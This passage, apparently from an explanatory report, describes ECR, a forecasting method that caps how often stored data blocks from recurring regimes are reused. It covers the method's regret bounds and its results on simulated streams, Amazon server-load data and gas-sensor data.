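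Detection delays and missed changes leave readings from other regimes in the stored blocks. Pooling more data reduces the noise in the forecast, but a contaminated block biases the forecast every time its regime returns. ECR therefore limits how much it uses each block. Whenever a block contributes to a forecast based on W readings, its exposure rises by 1/W, and ECR retires it once the exposure reaches a cap, usually 4. Newer blocks from the same regime take its place. Gafni and colleagues construct a stream on which the method without a cap has regret of at least nearly order T^(5/8), compared with √T for perfect reuse.

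With the cap, ECR matches the growth rate of perfect reuse up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of changes is at most of order √T. A lower bound shows that no method can do so if changes are much more frequent, because each change causes an unavoidable detection delay.

The researchers simulated short regimes that the detector nearly always missed, and varied how much of the early history came from the wrong regime. Compared with unlimited reuse, the cap increased regret by 14 when none of the history came from the wrong regime and reduced it by 241 when 40 percent did.

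Gafni and colleagues also built test streams from the Amazon data, using the recorded noise and repeating the three levels in random order, with 23 changes in 12,288 readings. Over 100 such streams, ECR's average regret was 16.9 percent lower than that of the same method without reuse. ECR also beat an exponentially weighted average on every stream. Because the researchers imposed the recurrence, the result doesn't show how often real server load returns to an earlier level.

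ECR gave a similar benefit on readings from an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors exposed to three concentrations of a chemical. Across 500 random orderings of the data, its mean absolute error was 0.091 parts per million, compared with 0.117 without reuse and 0.112 for the exponentially weighted average.

Reuse helps less when the error is squared. In a simulation by Gafni and colleagues, the percentage saved by reuse fell steadily as the power of the error rose from 1 to 2, though some of the saving remained. The earlier figures suggest that this is because most of the loss comes from the detection delay, which reuse doesn't shorten. After a jump of one standard deviation, the delay accounts for about 50 of ATC's total loss of 57, and relearning for only about 7.
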